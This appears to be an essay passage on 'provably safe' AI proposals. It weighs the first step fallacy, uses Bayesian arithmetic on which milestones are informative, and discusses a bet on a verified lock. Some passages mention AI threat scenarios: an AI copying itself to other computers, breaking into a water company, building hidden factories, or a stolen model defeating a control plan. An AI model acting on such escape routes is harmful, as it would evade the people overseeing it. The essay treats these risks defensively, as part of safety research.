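Omohundro answered the talk with his and Tegmark's argument that powerful AI systems will find the flaws in anything built without a proof. If proofs turn out to be unobtainable for general AI, that argument would become a reason not to build it.

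Hatfield-Dodds went as far as calling the whole approach "vaporware", a product that is announced but never delivered. A defender replied that the 2024 framework was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA and others would test it. Since then, a large amount of verified software has appeared, but ARIA cancelled the phase that would have tested gatekeepers on physical systems.

### Is secure software an AI safety agenda?

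Hatfield-Dodds, a sceptic, said that better software security would be great, "but it's not really an AI safety agenda". He later added that it can be part of one. His talk gave two reasons why building verified tools can't replace work on general AI. First, explicit software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so companies will keep using learned systems. Second, a tool becomes an agent as soon as someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries out the answer.

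Ammann replies that secure infrastructure limits the damage an AI could do, whoever built it and whatever its goals. An AI can copy itself to other computers only if it has a way into them. A commenter adds that the leading AI companies could not stop a determined government from stealing their models. If a company used a fairly trustworthy AI to help control more dangerous ones, a stolen copy could defeat the plan.

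Verified software would protect people from an AI without making the AI itself safe, just as door locks protect people without making burglars honest. How much it protects them depends on which routes to harm it closes. It could stop an AI from breaking into a water company through a memory error, but not from misusing access the company had given it. Another critic imagined an AI that builds its own factories in a hidden place, where other people's secure infrastructure would not stop it. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI systems could be a huge problem and said he did not yet understand the dynamics well.

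Secure software therefore belongs in a plan for AI safety. Its success is evidence about how well people can defend computers, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone could guarantee the AI's own behaviour.

### The first step fallacy

People have misjudged early successes in AI before. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that machines could already think, learn and create, and would in the visible future handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but a computer did not beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of optimism the first step fallacy. Dreyfus (2012) explains in *A History of First Step Fallacies* that it is the mistake of treating an early success as the start of a continuous path to the goal, as if someone who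 had climbed a hill could reach the sky by walking further uphill.

The history is also a warning to sceptics that a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. Dreyfus wrote that the researchers of the 1960s had condemned their enterprise to failure by trying to write down the rules of thought. But computers later did much of what Simon had promised, largely because researchers trained neural networks instead.

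In his 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a neural network that had learned to add numbers. A program worked out the network's method and rewrote it in Python, and a proof in Dafny then showed that the Python version adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example and concluded that the larger task was "actually not impossible". He thought this made it easier to defend a ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds.

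The toy example shows that people can extract verified code from at least one neural network. But everyone agrees on what addition is, so the example is not evidence about abilities that lack a definition. Tegmark's argument is sound but modest if "not impossible" means only that nobody has ruled out the general case, but it commits the fallacy if the phrase means that the general case is likely.

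Extrapolating from a success to the next step is reasonable if that step requires only more of the same work. If the step adds a problem that the earlier work never faced, the success does not show that the new problem can be solved.

| From | To | What the next step adds | Does success support the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verified kernel | Much larger verified programs | Mostly more code | Yes, and AI has greatly increased the amount of proof people can produce |
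| A verified program | A certified controller for a jet or grid | A physical model that people must measure and keep up to date | In part, because the proof methods carry over but the model does not |
| A certified controller | A robot among the public | People's choices, and harms that are harder to define | Only a little |
| A robot in one building | A general AI acting anywhere | Effects and harms that nobody has listed | Hardly at all |

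The fallacy therefore applies to someone who expects a guarantee for general AI because AI has verified small programs, but not to someone who expects AI to verify web browsers for the same reason. Physical demonstrations fall between these two cases, so a failed one would also be worth knowing about.

### How much is one success worth?

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change someone's opinion. Let G be the claim that the general case is achievable. After a success, the probability of G is:

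*P(G | success) = P(success | G) × P(G) / P(success)*

The bottom line, P(success), is the overall chance of success, counting both the case where G is true and the case where it is false. All the numbers that follow illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

Suppose a funder starts with a 10 percent probability that the general case is achievable (G). A team then verifies a software library, which the funder had thought was 95 percent likely if G is true and 90 percent likely if it is false. Out of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, the team succeeds in 95 of the 100 where G is true and 810 of the 900 where it is false. G is therefore true in 95 of the 905 possibilities where the team succeeds, so the success raises the funder's probability from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent.

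Now suppose a team writes a specification for an open physical setting, such as the hospital where the robot works among patients and visitors. Outsiders then spend a year trying to cause harm that the specification doesn't rule out. The funder thinks the specification has a 50 percent chance of surviving this test if G is true and a 10 percent chance if G is false.

| Milestone (illustrative numbers) | Chance of success if G is true | Chance of success if G is false | Probability of G after success | Probability of G after failure |
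|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified library | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | About 5% |
| Open physical specification that survives a year of attack | 50% | 10% | 36% | About 6% |

The library's success can barely raise the funder's estimate of the probability that general AI could be guaranteed safe, because the funder expected the library to succeed whether or not that was true. A failure would have halved the estimate, but it had less than a 10 percent chance of happening. The physical specification has only a 14 percent chance of surviving, so a funder who pays for informative tests should expect most of them to fail.

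Once an AI has verified a few libraries, everyone expects it to verify similar ones whether or not G is true, so each further success has almost no effect on the probability of G. If the funder treated 123 verified libraries as 123 independent pieces of evidence with these numbers, that probability would rise from 10 to about 99 percent, which would be absurd. New evidence has to come from a different kind of test.

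People who start with different opinions will still disagree after the test. If the specification survives, someone who began at 1 percent should move to about 5 percent, and someone who began at 30 percent to about 68 percent, because both multiply their odds by five. They can therefore debate the factor of five before the test without first agreeing on how likely the general case is.

### What makes a milestone informative?

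A milestone is informative if success is much more likely when the general case is achievable than when it isn't. For guaranteed-safe AI, an informative milestone must therefore test the world model and the specification, which are more uncertain than proof search because AI has already shown that it can find very long proofs. There must also be a real chance of failure. If success is 90 percent likely even when the general case is unachievable, then a success can raise a 10 percent probability that the general case is achievable to at most 11 percent.

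How people run the test matters as much as what it tests. The table starts with the physical specification and then shows three ways to spoil the test, changing one thing in each row.

| Version of the test (illustrative numbers) | Reported success if G is true | Reported success if G is false | Probability of G after a reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| The attackers are weak | 70% | 50% | 13% |
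| The team tries ten independent goals and reports only a success | 99.9% | 65% | 15% |
| The team judges itself and passes 30% of its failures | 65% | 37% | 16% |

Teams should therefore set the goal in advance, and outsiders should attack the system and judge the result. Even an honest team that has worked on a specification for two years may regard a successful attack as outside the scope of the test, especially if nobody wrote down the scope beforehand.

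The verified lock that Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed led to a bet that meets most of these conditions. Hatfield-Dodds offered to stake up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that the project would fail or that nobody would attempt it. At those odds, he would break even if the lock had about a 9 percent chance. Goldhaber accepted terms along these lines:

- By the end of 2026, someone has a formally verified design for a lock that can't be mechanically picked, and has made at least three copies.
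- The design allows at least 1,000 different keys, and the attackers can study it in advance.
- By the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed.
- An arbiter whom both sides chose beforehand settles disputes.

If nobody makes a credible attempt to pick the lock, neither side wins. Goldhaber later put his chances below 10 percent, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months.

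The bet also shows how hard it is to define a goal in advance. One commenter asked whether using a custom-built device that does something very surprising would count as picking. Another answered that defining "pick" is a large part of the problem, so the bettors should leave it to the arbiter. If a lock survived the attempts to pick it, that would be good evidence that people can model a physical object and an intelligent attacker together. It would be weaker evidence about general AI, because a lock has few parts and everyone knows what it is for.

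If nobody builds the lock, Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet, but that outcome would be less informative than a lock that was built and then broken. People may have tried and found the proof too difficult, or they may have lacked money or interest. A funder who wants to learn from failure has to pay for a serious attempt.

### Other reasons to fund a milestone

A result can be very useful without being evidence about general AI. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries exposed hundreds of bugs, and each fix helps people even if nobody ever guarantees that a general AI is safe. Auto GCAS has saved pilots' lives, though no proof about the system has been reported.

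A milestone may also produce tools that later work needs. Any version of the general case that relies on formal proofs will need a trustworthy proof checker, and probably a language in which experts can describe physical systems. Building these tools can make the general case more achievable, but it doesn't show that the general case was achievable all along. The tools may also be far from sufficient. For example, even a perfect proof checker would not help anyone decide what a hospital robot must never do.

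Failed tests can also produce useful tools. If attackers defeat the robot's specification in the third month, the funder's probability for the general case should fall, but the team still has a list of attacks that worked, a model of the corridors, and software that the next team can use. Whether to fund that next attempt depends on what it would cost, how useful a safer robot would be, and the chance of eventually guaranteeing that a general AI is safe.
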